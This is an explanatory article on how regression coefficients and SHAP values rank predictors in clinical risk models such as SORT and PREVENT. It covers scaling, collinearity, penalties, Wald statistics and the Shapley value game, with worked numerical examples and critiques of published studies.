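# Regression Coefficients and SHAP Values in Clinical Prediction Models: When They Agree and What Disagreement Means for Clinicians

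## Two ways of saying which predictors matter in a clinical risk model

A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that turns a patient's data into a probability. Diagnostic models estimate the chance that a patient has a condition now, and prognostic models estimate the chance of a later event, such as a fracture or death. Doctors use them to decide whom to refer, monitor or treat. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a guideline on how to report such models, lists the Framingham score for cardiovascular disease, the Gail model for breast cancer, EuroSCORE II for heart surgery and FRAX for osteoporotic fractures among the best known. Researchers publish thousands of new models every year.

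A model's predictors are its inputs, such as age or a laboratory value, and people who use the output often want to know which of them mattered. Researchers commonly answer in one of two ways. In a regression model, each predictor has a coefficient, which is a fixed number in the model's formula. A more complex model has no such number, so researchers compute SHAP values afterwards, using a formula from game theory to divide the difference between one patient's prediction and the average prediction among the predictors. Either coefficients or SHAP values can be used to rank the predictors by importance. Some studies report both rankings, and it is not obvious what a reader should conclude when the rankings agree or differ.

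### A risk score at the bedside

The Surgical Outcome Risk Tool (SORT) estimates an adult's chance of dying within 30 days of an operation other than heart surgery. The review *Perioperative risk scores* reports that British researchers derived the tool, a logistic regression, from over 16,000 patients. The model used data from NCEPOD, the British enquiry into patient deaths. NCEPOD's *The Surgical Outcome Risk Tool (SORT)* records that the web calculator has been online since 2015. A doctor enters six facts, all available before the operation: age, any cancer in the last five years, the urgency, specialty and severity of the surgery, and the ASA grade, an anaesthetist's rating of general health from I (healthy) to V (close to death).

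Semenas, Helleberg and colleagues (2023), in *Surgical Outcome Risk Tool (SORT) to predict 30-day postoperative mortality*, print the whole equation. It starts from −7.366 and adds a fixed amount for each thing that is true of the patient. Take a woman of 82 with ASA grade III who needs urgent, complex bowel surgery and has no cancer:

| Term | Coefficient | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | −7.366 | |
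| ASA grade III | +1.411 | 4.1 |
| Aged 80 or over | +1.591 | 4.9 |
| Urgent surgery | +1.657 | 5.2 |
| High-risk specialty | +0.712 | 2.0 |
| Complex surgery | +0.381 | 1.5 |
| Sum | −1.614 | |

The sum is the log-odds of death, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the probability of death. Exponentiating the sum gives the odds, e^(−1.614) = 0.199, or about one death for every five survivals. Dividing 0.199 by 1.199 gives p = 0.166, a risk of about 17%. The model uses log-odds because they can take any value, as a weighted sum can, whereas a probability must lie between 0 and 1. Every possible sum therefore converts to a valid risk.

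A coefficient is therefore the change in log-odds for a one-unit rise in its predictor, with the other predictors held fixed. Medical papers often report the odds ratio instead, which is e raised to the power of the coefficient and is the factor by which the odds multiply. In SORT, cancer has a coefficient of 0.667, which gives an odds ratio of about 1.9. If the 82-year-old woman also had cancer, her risk would rise from 17% to 28%. For a healthy 40-year-old having a minor planned operation, the same coefficient raises the risk from 0.06% to 0.12%. Cancer has the same effect on both patients' log-odds, but its effect on the woman's probability is about 180 times larger.

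Semenas and colleagues tested the SORT equation on 17,965 Swedish patients, of whom 284 died within 30 days, and found an AUC of 0.91. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also written AUROC) is the usual summary of how well a model tells patients apart. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) explain in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that it is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who had the event was given a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient who did not. It is 0.5 for a model that cannot tell them apart and 1 for a perfect model. The AUC also depends on the mix of patients. Among 1,807 high-risk patients in the same Swedish data, SORT's AUC was only 0.79.

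AUC depends only on the order of the predictions. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every predicted probability by 100 would not change a cancer model's AUC, even though a woman at extreme risk would then look safe. How well predicted risks match observed rates is a separate property, called calibration. AUC also does not show which predictors produced the order, so two models with the same AUC can rely on quite different facts about the patient.

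### Models without a short equation

Four other kinds of model are common in this literature. LASSO is a regression fitted with a penalty on the total size of the coefficients, which shrinks them and sets some to exactly zero, removing those predictors from the model. A random forest pools the outputs of many decision trees, each a sequence of splits such as "over 70 or not" grown on a different random resample of the patients. Gradient-boosted trees (XGBoost is a popular version) are grown one after another, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. A neural network passes the inputs through layers of weighted sums, with a non-linear step after each layer. Trees and neural networks can pick up thresholds and interactions (where one predictor's effect depends on another) automatically, but a standard logistic regression includes them only if the analyst specifies them.

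Unlike a regression, a forest of 200 trees has no table of coefficients that a clinician can work through at the bedside, and Collins and colleagues remark that with some machine-learning models even the list of predictors is unclear. Whether a more complex model predicts better depends on the data. Hu (2025), in *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling*, cites a 2019 analysis of 145 comparisons at low risk of bias, all on tabular data, in which machine learning had no advantage in AUC over logistic regression. Hu adds that a random forest may need more than 20 times as many events per candidate predictor as logistic regression to perform stably. Many hospital projects can therefore choose between a regression and something more complex, and the kind of explanation each can offer is part of that choice.

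### Built-in and added explanations

An explanation is intrinsic when a reader takes it directly from the model's own parameters, as with SORT, and post-hoc when a separate procedure produces it after the model is finished. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, classify logistic regression and single decision trees as intrinsic and SHAP as post-hoc. Zhang, Xu and Smith (2026), in *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models*, make the same distinction. They accept post-hoc explanations for clinical use if researchers test their stability, and they want an intrinsically readable model kept as a benchmark wherever it predicts about as well. Researchers can also compute SHAP values for a logistic regression, which gives them both kinds of explanation for the same formula.

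A second, independent distinction is whether a clinician wants to know which predictors matter most in the model across a whole cohort, or why one patient received a particular prediction. SHAP values explain a single patient's prediction. In an example from Padmanabhan and colleagues, the average risk is 10% and the patient's is 15%. The extra five percentage points consist of +2 for age, +4 for blood pressure and −1 for current medication. To rank predictors for the cohort, researchers average the absolute SHAP values of each predictor over many patients (mean absolute SHAP). Coefficients, by contrast, are the same for every patient, and they describe an individual only when multiplied by that patient's values. For example, urgency adds 1.657 to the log-odds for the 82-year-old woman and nothing for a patient with a planned operation.

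The ranking of predictors across a cohort can be a poor guide to how they affect an individual patient's prediction. Padmanabhan and colleagues trained a random forest to detect coronary artery disease, and two of its leading predictors were the type of chest pain and the slope of one segment of the exercise electrocardiogram. For one randomly chosen patient, chest pain type lowered the predicted probability by 0.15 and the slope raised it by 0.14. Both predictors were important for that patient, but their effects nearly cancelled out.

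### How common each practice is

Few machine-learning studies of surgical outcomes up to mid-2023 used SHAP or coefficients to explain their models. *What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction* (Dong, Ke and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 190 such studies, from a search covering January 2013 to June 2023. Only 56 (29.5%) reported any method of explanation. SHAP was the most common, with 26 studies. Another 16 used impurity importance, which scores a predictor by how much its splits improve a set of decision trees, and 10 used coefficients.

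The figure for coefficients is oddly low given that Dong and colleagues also found regularised regression (the family that includes LASSO) to be the most common type of model. Presumably many authors fitted a regression alongside several other models and never presented its coefficients as an explanation.

*Explainable Machine Learning Predictive Models for Surgical Site Infections* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a newer review that searched the literature up to July 2026, but it answers a narrower question. It collected 98 models that predict infections after surgery. Of the 47 black-box models with a named explanation method, 27 used SHAP; of the 22 regression-based models, 18 came with coefficients. The review included only explained models, so its counts show which methods researchers choose when they explain a model, but not how many researchers leave their models unexplained. The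 share who do so seems to vary a lot between fields. In the kidney disease review *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* (2026), only 16 of 169 studies had an explicit explanation method.

When studies include explanations, these mostly describe the whole cohort. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit Sepsis* (2026) covers 64 studies with some form of explanation, most often SHAP, and the result was usually a ranking of predictors across all patients. Such a ranking is also the easiest kind of explanation to compare with a list of regression coefficients.

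### Why papers print both rankings

Li, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable machine learning for predicting venous thromboembolism in septic shock patients*, did exactly that. Venous thromboembolism means blood clots in the deep veins or the lungs, and septic shock is an infection so severe that the patient needs drugs to keep up blood pressure. Of 733 such patients at a hospital in Xi'an, 130 developed clots. Two screening steps cut several dozen candidate predictors down to six blood tests: two products of clot breakdown (D-dimer and FDP), two clotting times (PT and APTT), the white cell count, and C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation. Li and colleagues then trained six kinds of model and chose the random forest. On patients from a second hospital they report an AUC of 0.97 for the forest and 0.83 for logistic regression. (These numbers need some caution. The paper gives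 the size of the second hospital's group as 257 in one place and 344 in another, and its discussion puts the forest's AUC there at 0.91.)

Li and colleagues explained the forest with SHAP. They also ranked the same six predictors by the absolute size of their standardised coefficients in the logistic regression "to check for consistency". Standardising rescales the coefficients so that predictors in different units can be compared. They reported a "similar pattern" in the two rankings, which they read as "confirming the robustness of the selected variables", but they gave no statistic for how similar the rankings were.

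Agreement between a forest's SHAP ranking and a regression's odds ratios reassures doctors because they have read odds ratios for decades, while few of them could check the software that produces the SHAP ranking. Padmanabhan and colleagues make a similar comparison on their heart data, using the forest's impurity importance instead of SHAP, and treat the overlap as a sign of "internal consistency". They caution that the overlap is not evidence that either model predicts well in new patients, and they attribute the differences in ranking to thresholds and interactions that the forest can capture and their regression cannot.

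In the septic shock study, the check could hardly have failed badly, because both models received the same six predictors and their lists could differ only in order. The check also uses the weaker model to validate the stronger one. If the forest really predicts so much better, it is presumably using something in the data that the regression misses, so a perfect match between their rankings would be a little strange.

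The deeper problem is that SHAP values from a random forest and coefficients from a regression differ in both the measure of importance and the underlying model. Comparing them mixes at least three questions.

One question is whether two measures agree about the same model. Computing coefficients and SHAP values for a single logistic regression tests this. The formula, patients and predictions are identical, so any disagreement (a measure gap) must come from how the two measures define importance.

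Another question is whether two models agree, which a study can test by applying one measure, such as mean absolute SHAP, to both the forest and the regression. A difference (a model gap) means that the models use the predictors differently. When a study varies both the measure and the model, the measure gap and the model gap can add up or cancel out. Readers then can't tell which gap caused a mismatch, or conclude from a match that either gap is small.

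Clinicians probably care most about whether either ranking is right about the patient. Both models learned from the same records, so they can share the same mistake. Li and colleagues name PT first among the forest's most influential predictors, with short clotting times predicting clots. Yet in their table of patient characteristics, the lower quartile of PT is 13.70 among patients without clots and 1.30 among patients with them. PT is normally measured in seconds, and healthy plasma takes about 11 to 13 seconds to clot, so 1.30 is not a possible result. It may be a misprint. It could also be an INR, a ratio that laboratories calculate from the same test, for which 1.30 is an ordinary value. If some INR results were entered in the PT column, a forest and a regression would both find that a very low PT predicts clots, and their rankings would agree because of a data-entry error.

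## What the size of a regression coefficient measures

The size of a regression coefficient depends partly on choices that have nothing to do with patients, such as whether the analyst entered age in years or in decades, so a predictor's importance can only sometimes be inferred directly from it. The septic shock study ranked the predictors in its regression by the size of their coefficients, on the common assumption that a bigger coefficient belongs to a more important predictor. In *Predicting Donor Kidney Discard Using Machine Learning*, Schliephacke, Schult and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of model for identifying donors whose kidneys nobody will transplant. They count it as an advantage of logistic regression that "feature importance can be directly inferred from the model coefficients".

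A coefficient is a partial effect, which is the effect of a one-unit change in its predictor with every other predictor in the model held fixed. It can therefore change when the analyst redefines the unit or adds or removes other predictors, even if the patients stay the same.

### Units and starting points

The size of a regression coefficient depends on the unit of its variable, so a larger coefficient doesn't necessarily mean a more important variable. *Development and Validation of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* (Khan, Matsushita and colleagues, 2024) derived equations for the risk of cardiovascular disease from the records of 3,281,919 adults. MDCalc, a website of medical calculators, lists all the coefficients. In the equation for a woman's ten-year risk, the coefficient is 0.867 for diabetes and 0.794 for age, which is measured in units of ten years. With age in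 single years, its coefficient would be 0.079, about an eleventh of the one for diabetes. In units of 20 years, it would be 1.588, nearly twice the one for diabetes. Every woman's predicted risk would be the same in all three versions.

Gelman (2007), in *Scaling regression inputs by dividing by two standard deviations*, gives a more extreme example, a regression of men's log earnings on height. The coefficient is 0.024 when height is measured in inches, 0.00096 in millimetres and 1,549 in miles.

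If a model has interactions, the size of a coefficient also depends on where the predictors' zero points are set. In PREVENT, the effect of diabetes on a woman's log-odds shrinks by 0.271 per decade of age, from 1.41 at 35 to 0.33 at 75. The printed coefficient of 0.867 is the effect at 55, because the equation subtracts 55 from age. Without that subtraction, the same model would have a diabetes coefficient of 2.35, which is the effect at age zero, even though the equation is meant for people between 30 and 79.

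### Rare conditions, categories and curves

Suppose that a regression gives a coefficient of 2.0 to a clotting disorder found in one patient in 200, and 0.5 to smoking, which is true of 40% of patients. The disorder multiplies a patient's odds by 7.4 and may well be the most important fact in that patient's record, but it adds nothing to the log-odds of the other 199. Smoking accounts for more of the variation in predictions across the cohort. The standard deviation of its contribution to the log-odds is 0.24, compared with 0.14 for the disorder. A ranking by raw coefficients puts the disorder first, which is reasonable for a patient who has it but misleading for the cohort as a whole.

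A predictor with several categories has no single coefficient. Analysts usually split it into indicator columns, each equal to 1 for patients in one category and 0 for everyone else, and leave out one category as the reference. Each coefficient compares its category with that reference. One of Gelman's examples is a model of which New York apartments have rodents, where the residents' ethnic group contributes +0.51 (Hispanic), +0.36 (Black), −0.17 (Asian) or −0.56 (white) to the log-odds. With white residents as the reference, the coefficients would be 0.92 for Black residents and 1.07 for Hispanic residents. With Black residents as the reference, the Hispanic coefficient would be 0.15. The predictions are identical, but a reader who ranks the columns by coefficient size would call Hispanic ethnicity a strong predictor in the first case and a weak one in the second.

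Gelman avoids the problem by treating ethnicity as one predictor and summarising how far its categories spread. Schliephacke and colleagues left indicator columns out of their table of influential predictors because a single column holds only part of the information in the original categorical variable.

Curves cause a similar difficulty. PREVENT's 30-year equation for women contains both age and its square, again in decades from 55:

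0.550 × (age − 55)/10 − 0.093 × [(age − 55)/10]²

The minus sign means that risk rises more slowly as age increases, not that age becomes protective. With the other predictors at their reference values, going from 35 to 45 adds 0.83 to the log-odds and going from 45 to 55 adds 0.64. Neither figure can be read from a single coefficient. If the equation counted age from zero instead of 55, the first coefficient would be 1.57 and the one on the square would stay at −0.093, again with no change in any prediction. The two coefficients therefore have to be interpreted together, by calculating their combined effect between two ages or plotting it.

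### What standardising repairs

A standardised coefficient is the raw coefficient multiplied by the standard deviation of its predictor. Analysts get the same number by dividing each predictor by its standard deviation before fitting an ordinary regression. The standardised coefficient does not depend on the predictor's units. Age in years has a coefficient one tenth as large as age in decades, but its standard deviation is ten times larger, so the product is the same.

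Standardising makes a coefficient depend on who is in the dataset. In a hypothetical general population where age has a standard deviation of 12 years and 10% of women have diabetes, the PREVENT coefficients at their reference point would standardise to 0.95 for age and 0.26 for diabetes. (The standard deviation of a yes/no predictor with prevalence q is the square root of q(1−q), here 0.3.) In a clinic where half the women have diabetes and ages have a standard deviation of only five years, the same equation would give 0.40 for age and 0.43 for diabetes, reversing their ranking.

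Yes/no predictors need a separate decision about scaling. When half of patients have a condition, its standard deviation is 0.5, so going from "no" to "yes" is a change of two standard deviations. A table that leaves yes/no predictors unscaled but divides continuous ones by one standard deviation therefore makes the continuous ones look too weak. Gelman found this in a 2006 trial report on antibiotics for bowel surgery, and recommends dividing by two standard deviations instead. That works less well for rare conditions. If 10% of patients have a condition, two standard deviations equal only 60% of the change from "no" to "yes". Gelman concedes that neither automatic rule solves every problem of interpretation.

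Standardising coefficients is harder in logistic regression because the outcome is yes or no, and its log-odds have no directly observed standard deviation. Some of the methods reviewed in *Six Approaches to Calculating Standardized Logistic Regression Coefficients* (2004) also divide by an estimated standard deviation for the outcome. In a worked example in *Standardized Coefficients in Logistic Regression*, the coefficient for a student's grade average is 1.319 when only the predictors are standardised and 0.491 when the outcome is too. This choice matters less for ranking coefficients within a model than for comparing their sizes between papers, because dividing every coefficient by the same number does not change their order.

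A standardised coefficient still describes a change in one predictor with the others held constant, but the standard deviation used to scale it describes how much that predictor varies among all patients. If two predictors nearly always move together, there may be almost no patients in whom one differs by a full standard deviation while the other stays the same. In *The fallacy of employing standardized regression coefficients and correlations*, Greenland, Schlesselman and Criqui (1986) object to any use of standardised coefficients as measures of effect.

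### Two readings of the same blood pressure

Suppose that a nurse measures systolic pressure twice, a few minutes apart, and the analyst enters both readings as predictors. Their correlation is 0.95. In truth each reading adds 0.2 to the log-odds per standard deviation, so a patient who is one standard deviation above average on both gets 0.4. Suppose also that the dataset is large enough to give each coefficient a standard error of 0.10 if the readings were unrelated. (The standard error is the typical amount by which an estimate varies between samples.)

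With a correlation of r between two standardised predictors, the variance of each coefficient grows by a factor of 1/(1−r²). This is the variance inflation factor, or VIF. The formula is exact for linear regression and a good guide for logistic regression. Here it is 10.3, so the standard error of each coefficient rises from 0.10 to 0.32. The standard error of their sum is still only 0.10. Two samples from the same population could easily give these results (constructed for illustration, with a starting value of −2):

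| | Sample A | Sample B |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient, first reading | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Coefficient, second reading | −0.12 | +0.46 |
| Sum of the two | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Risk, both readings 1 SD above average | 17.2% | 16.2% |
| Risk, first reading 1.5 SD above, second 0.5 SD above | 22.5% | 12.8% |

In sample A the first reading looks important and the second slightly protective, and in sample B the roles are reversed. Only patients whose two readings differ provide evidence about which reading matters more, and there are very few such patients. For everyone else, the readings affect the predicted risk only through the sum of their coefficients, which can be estimated well from the data. This is why textbooks can say that collinearity (strong correlation among predictors) does not harm predictions. The exception is the unusual patient in the last row, whose readings disagree and for whom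 the two models give quite different risks.

*The Role of Muscle Strength, Physical Activity, Perceived Stress, and Sleep Quality*, a 2026 study of people with hypertension, has a real example of such a pair. Its linear regression for diastolic pressure in women includes hamstring strength in both the dominant and the non-dominant leg. The coefficients are +0.27 and −0.28, with VIFs above 10. The −0.28 is statistically significant on its own (p = 0.04), but the two coefficients add up to almost zero, and the model explains 5% of the variation, no better than chance would produce with nine predictors. The study advises caution about the result.

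Besides making a coefficient noisier, correlated predictors can change what it measures. Vatcheva, Lee and colleagues (2016), in *Multicollinearity in Regression Analyses Conducted in Epidemiologic Studies*, used body mass index (BMI) and waist circumference (correlation 0.86) to predict systolic pressure in a Texan cohort. Without BMI in the model, each extra centimetre of waist was associated with a 0.13 mmHg higher pressure. Adding BMI changed the coefficient to −0.08 and doubled its standard error from 0.02 to 0.04. Some of that shift may be chance (p = 0.053), but the two coefficients also measure different things. The −0.08 is the difference per centimetre of waist between people of the same BMI, and there is no reason why it should resemble the difference between people with large and small waists in general.

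The VIFs in the Texan data were below 5, which is acceptable by a common rule of thumb. A high VIF is not always a problem. In an example from SSCC's *No Multicollinearity*, hours worked and its square have VIFs of 10.9 and 10.1 simply because one is a function of the other.

Many researchers avoid unstable coefficients by dropping one of two correlated predictors. For example, *Comparison of systemic immunoinflammatory biomarkers for assessing severe abdominal aortic calcification* removed waist circumference and kept BMI. The remaining coefficient is then stable, but it reflects whatever the two predictors had in common. The absence of waist circumference from the table therefore doesn't mean that it is uninformative.

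*Logistic regression*, an article for sociologists, points out that leaving a predictor out of a logistic regression can change the other coefficients even when that predictor is uncorrelated with the rest. Suppose that a risk factor multiplies the odds by 4 in every patient. Half the patients are frail, and frailty is equally common with and without the risk factor. The factor raises the risk from 10% to 31% among robust patients and from 60% to 86% among frail ones. A model that leaves out frailty estimates only the average risks, 35% and 58%, which correspond to an odds ratio of 2.6. The coefficient falls from 1.39 to 0.95 even though there is no confounding. Two research groups with different lists of predictors can therefore publish different coefficients for the same risk factor without either making a mistake.

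### What penalties do to the pair

LASSO penalizes the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, while ridge regression penalizes the sum of their squares. This difference has a large effect on the coefficients of the two blood pressure readings.

If the two readings are identical, any two coefficients that add up to 0.4 fit equally well. An even split of 0.2 and 0.2 has a sum of squares of 0.08, compared with 0.16 for putting all the weight on one reading and 0.33 for the erratic combination of 0.55 and −0.15. Ridge regression therefore splits the effect evenly. LASSO penalizes the sum of absolute values, which is 0.70 for the erratic combination but 0.4 for both the even split and the single reading. It therefore rules out the erratic combination but does not distinguish between the other two. When real readings differ a little, small chance variations in the sample determine how LASSO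 divides the effect. Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2010), in *Regularization Paths for Generalized Linear Models via Coordinate Descent*, write that LASSO tends to "pick one and ignore the rest". They also describe the elastic net, a mixture of the two penalties that reduces this arbitrariness.

Ridge regression and LASSO can both mislead someone who ranks predictors by coefficient size. If a model includes two nearly identical blood pressure readings, ridge regression gives each about half the coefficient that a single reading would get, so blood pressure looks half as important. With ten near-copies, each coefficient would be about a tenth of the original. LASSO may rank one reading near the top and give the other a coefficient of zero, and the two may switch places in the next sample.

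A model can leave out predictors that affect the outcome and still be about as accurate. *Review and evaluation of penalised regression methods for risk prediction* simulated data with seven predictors, four of which had pairwise correlations of 0.8, and only three events per predictor. LASSO could select a more or less random subset of those four, even though they all affected the outcome. The median C-statistic (the AUC, for a yes/no outcome) was 0.868 for LASSO, 0.872 for ridge and 0.862 with no penalty.

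Penalties also make the predictions depend on the predictors' units. In an ordinary regression, changing age from decades to years shrinks its coefficient but leaves the predictions unchanged. In a penalised regression, the smaller coefficient is also penalised less, which can determine whether LASSO keeps age in the model. Analysts therefore normally standardise the predictors first. When a categorical predictor is coded as several indicator columns, plain LASSO can drop some categories and keep others. A variant called the grouped LASSO keeps or drops them together.

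### Effect size and statistical evidence

A predictor can have strong statistical evidence behind it but hardly any effect. The usual measure of evidence in a logistic regression is the Wald chi-squared value, which is the coefficient divided by its standard error, then squared. Changing a predictor's units multiplies both the coefficient and its standard error by the same factor, so the Wald value stays the same. Because most statistical software also prints it automatically, it is tempting to use it in place of a standardised coefficient.

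Nakajima and Sekine (2025), in *Correlations Between Wald Chi-Squared Values and Standardized Beta-Coefficients in Regression Analysis*, propose this use. They ran five analyses, three on Japanese health-check records and two on open datasets. They compared how the predictors ranked by Wald value, by standardised coefficient, and by the importance scores of a commercial machine-learning program that uses boosted trees and neural networks. The figures below are rank correlations, where 1 means an identical order.

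| Outcome | Predictors | Wald vs machine learning | Standardised coefficient vs machine learning | Wald vs standardised coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight gain of 10% | 14 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Fall in HDL cholesterol | 10 | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Percentage weight change | 14 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| High blood pressure, medical students | 7 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Neonatal diabetes | 6 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.00 |

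Nakajima and Sekine regard the theory behind these correlations as unclear. For the last column, though, most of the explanation is algebra. When effects are small, the Wald value of a predictor is roughly

n × v × (standardised coefficient)² / VIF

where n is the number of patients and v is the average of p(1−p) over their predicted risks. Both n and v are the same for every predictor in a model. If the VIFs are similar too, ranking by Wald value is the same as ranking by the square of the standardised coefficient. The published table for the medical students confirms it: dividing each Wald value by the squared coefficient gives between about 7,560 and 8,000 for all seven predictors, a spread of only 6%. A perfect rank correlation there is no more surprising than one between the radius and the area of a set of circles.

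The match with machine learning is real but harder to interpret, because the comparison changes both the measure and the model. The Wald value's biggest advantage, a correlation of 0.94 against 0.73 for HDL cholesterol, is based on only ten predictors, so a few swaps in rank can change the correlation a lot.

The formula also shows why Wald values are a poor measure of importance: they grow in proportion to the sample size, n. Among the 86,151 medical students, heart rate has a Wald value of 7.8 (p ≈ 0.005). Yet an increase of one standard deviation in heart rate multiplies the odds of high blood pressure by only 1.03, and the whole regression has an AUC of 0.516, barely better than chance. With a tenth as many students and the same coefficient, heart rate would be no more or less useful as a predictor, but its Wald value would be about 0.8, which is not significant.

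Collinearity also distorts Wald values. In the blood pressure example, a reading with its true coefficient of 0.2 and a standard error of 0.32 has a Wald value of 0.4, which looks negligible, although the sum of the two readings' coefficients has a Wald value of about 16. Someone who removed every predictor with a low Wald value at once would remove blood pressure from the model entirely. *Six Approaches to Calculating Standardized Logistic Regression Coefficients* rates the coefficient divided by its standard error, whose square is the Wald value, as the least attractive of its six options.

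### How the output moves

None of these problems changes the coefficient's literal meaning. For a nonsmoking 55-year-old woman with a systolic pressure of 130, normal kidney function, average cholesterol, no diabetes and no relevant medication, every term in PREVENT's ten-year equation is zero except the starting value of −3.308, which gives a risk of 3.5%. A pressure of 150 would add 0.360 to that value and raise her risk to 5.0%. Diabetes with a pressure of 130 would add 0.867 and raise it to 8.0%, above the 7.5% that the 2025 American hypertension guideline uses as a marker of increased risk.

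For a 75-year-old woman who is otherwise the same, diabetes adds only 0.326 to the log-odds, but it raises her risk from 15.2% to 19.9%. This increase of 4.7 percentage points is slightly larger than the younger woman's 4.5 points because the older woman's starting risk is higher.

A clinician can use this calculation to find exactly how PREVENT's output changes when one entry changes, for any patient and any predictor. PREVENT also adds 0.315 to the log-odds for a woman who takes blood pressure drugs, but this doesn't mean that stopping them would lower her risk.

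## What a SHAP value measures

SHAP values split the difference between a patient's prediction and the average prediction among the model's predictors, using a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. To apply the rule, an analyst has to decide what the model would predict for the patient if some of the predictors were unknown. There is more than one reasonable way to do this, so two analysts can correctly compute different SHAP values for the same prediction from the same model.

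### Sharing out a prediction

In Shapley's game, a group of players earns a payout by working together. A function v gives the amount that each subset of players, called a coalition, would earn on its own. The problem is how to divide the full payout when a player's contribution depends on who else is in the coalition.

In a prediction model, the predictors are the players and the prediction is the payout. For example, SORT gives the 82-year-old woman a 16.6% risk of death. We hold the type of surgery fixed and treat her age, her ASA grade and the urgency as the three players. If a coalition leaves out a predictor, we replace that predictor's value with one for which SORT adds nothing, such as a planned operation instead of an urgent one.

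| Facts in the coalition | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.19% |
| ASA grade | 0.77% |
| Age | 0.92% |
| Urgency | 0.98% |
| ASA grade and age | 3.66% |
| ASA grade and urgency | 3.90% |
| Age and urgency | 4.63% |
| All three | 16.60% |

Urgency raises the risk by 0.79 percentage points if it comes first and by 12.94 points if the other two facts are already in place. Shapley's solution is to let the players join one at a time, note what each adds on arrival, and average over every possible order. Three players can arrive in six orders. Urgency comes first in two of them, last in two, and second in the other two (once after ASA grade and once after age). Its Shapley value is therefore

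(2 × 0.79 + 3.13 + 3.71 + 2 × 12.94) / 6 = 5.7 percentage points.

The same calculation gives 5.6 points for age and 5.1 for ASA grade, and the three add up to the full increase of 16.4 points. For M players, the Shapley value of player j is

φ_j = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain j, and |S| is the number of players in S. The first bracket is the proportion of all orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before j. The second bracket is what j adds to S.

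The usual argument for this formula is that it is the only rule with all four of the following properties, which *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) restates for prediction. The shares add up to the difference between the patient's prediction and the average prediction (efficiency). Two predictors that contribute equally to every coalition get equal shares (symmetry). A predictor that adds nothing to any coalition gets zero (the dummy property). If a model is a sum of smaller models, each predictor's share is the sum of its shares in the smaller models (linearity). Linearity allows software to explain a random forest by explaining each tree and averaging the results.

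### From the game to SHAP

In 2010, Štrumbelj and Kononenko proposed using Shapley values to explain predictions, according to the *shapr* software paper (2025). The version that became popular comes from Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). They noticed that six existing explanation methods all produced a baseline plus one number for each predictor. They then proved that only Shapley values give an explanation of this form with three properties. The baseline and the numbers must add up to the prediction, and an absent input must get zero. If the model changes so that a predictor contributes more to every coalition, its number also cannot fall, a property called consistency. They named the method SHAP, for "SHapley Additive exPlanations".

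Lundberg and Lee also had to define the game by assigning a value v(S) to each set S of predictors. An older method for regressions fitted a new model to every subset of the predictors, which for 20 predictors means over a million models. SHAP uses one fitted model and defines v(S) as the model's average prediction given the patient's values for the predictors in S. When S is empty, v(S) is the average prediction over all patients, which serves as the baseline, and when S includes every predictor, v(S) is the patient's own prediction.

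The SORT example used a different game, in which the baseline was a single low-risk patient. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, favour this kind of baseline. They also point out that the uniqueness theorem guarantees a unique set of shares only after someone has chosen v. Because researchers have chosen v in many ways, with very different results, Sundararajan and Najmi call the uniqueness result "meaningless" for model explanation. That may be too harsh, because the theorem rules out other ways of splitting the payout in any given game. But it doesn't determine which game to use, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, judge that this choice is often the most consequential in a Shapley-based explanation.

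### Two ways to withhold a predictor

Suppose a model uses weight and BMI, and a coalition contains the patient's weight, 120 kg, but not the BMI. Interventional SHAP substitutes the BMIs of other patients, whatever they weigh, and averages the resulting predictions. Some of these combinations are unrealistic, since a person who weighs 120 kg and has a BMI of 19 would be 2.5 metres tall. Conditional SHAP uses only BMIs that are plausible for someone who weighs 120 kg. The two versions always agree if the predictors are independent, but clinical predictors rarely are.

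The difference is easiest to see in a model that doesn't use one of its inputs. Suppose there are two predictors, x1 and x2, and the prediction is f = x1. Both predictors have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and they are jointly normal with correlation r, so the best guess for x1 given x2 is r·x2.

| Known predictors | v, interventional | v, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
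| x1 only | x1 | x1 |
| x2 only | 0 | r·x2 |
| Both | x1 | x1 |

The versions differ only in the third row. When only x2 is known, interventional SHAP still draws x1 from the whole population, where its average is 0. Conditional SHAP takes into account that a patient with a high x2 probably also has a high x1.

Two predictors can be added in two orders, so each predictor's share is the average of its contributions in those orders. Interventional SHAP gives x1 to the first predictor and 0 to the second. In conditional SHAP, x2 adds r·x2 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so its share is r·x2/2. The first predictor gets the rest, x1 − r·x2/2. For a patient with x1 = x2 = 1 and a correlation of 0.9, interventional SHAP gives the predictors 1 and 0, while conditional SHAP gives them 0.55 and 0.45, even though the model never uses the second predictor.

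The result is even stranger for a patient with x1 = 0 and x2 = 1. The prediction is exactly average, so there is nothing to explain, and interventional SHAP gives both predictors zero. Conditional SHAP gives −0.45 to x1 and +0.45 to x2. These values describe what we learn about the output from each predictor. Someone who knew only x2 would have expected a higher prediction, and learning x1 corrects that expectation. But a doctor who saw the values on a screen would probably think that x2 had raised the patient's risk.

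The dummy property still holds. In the conditional game, x2 changes the value of one coalition, so it isn't a dummy player, even though the model ignores it. Sundararajan and Najmi explain that the axioms apply to the value function v, but users naturally read them as guarantees about the model f.

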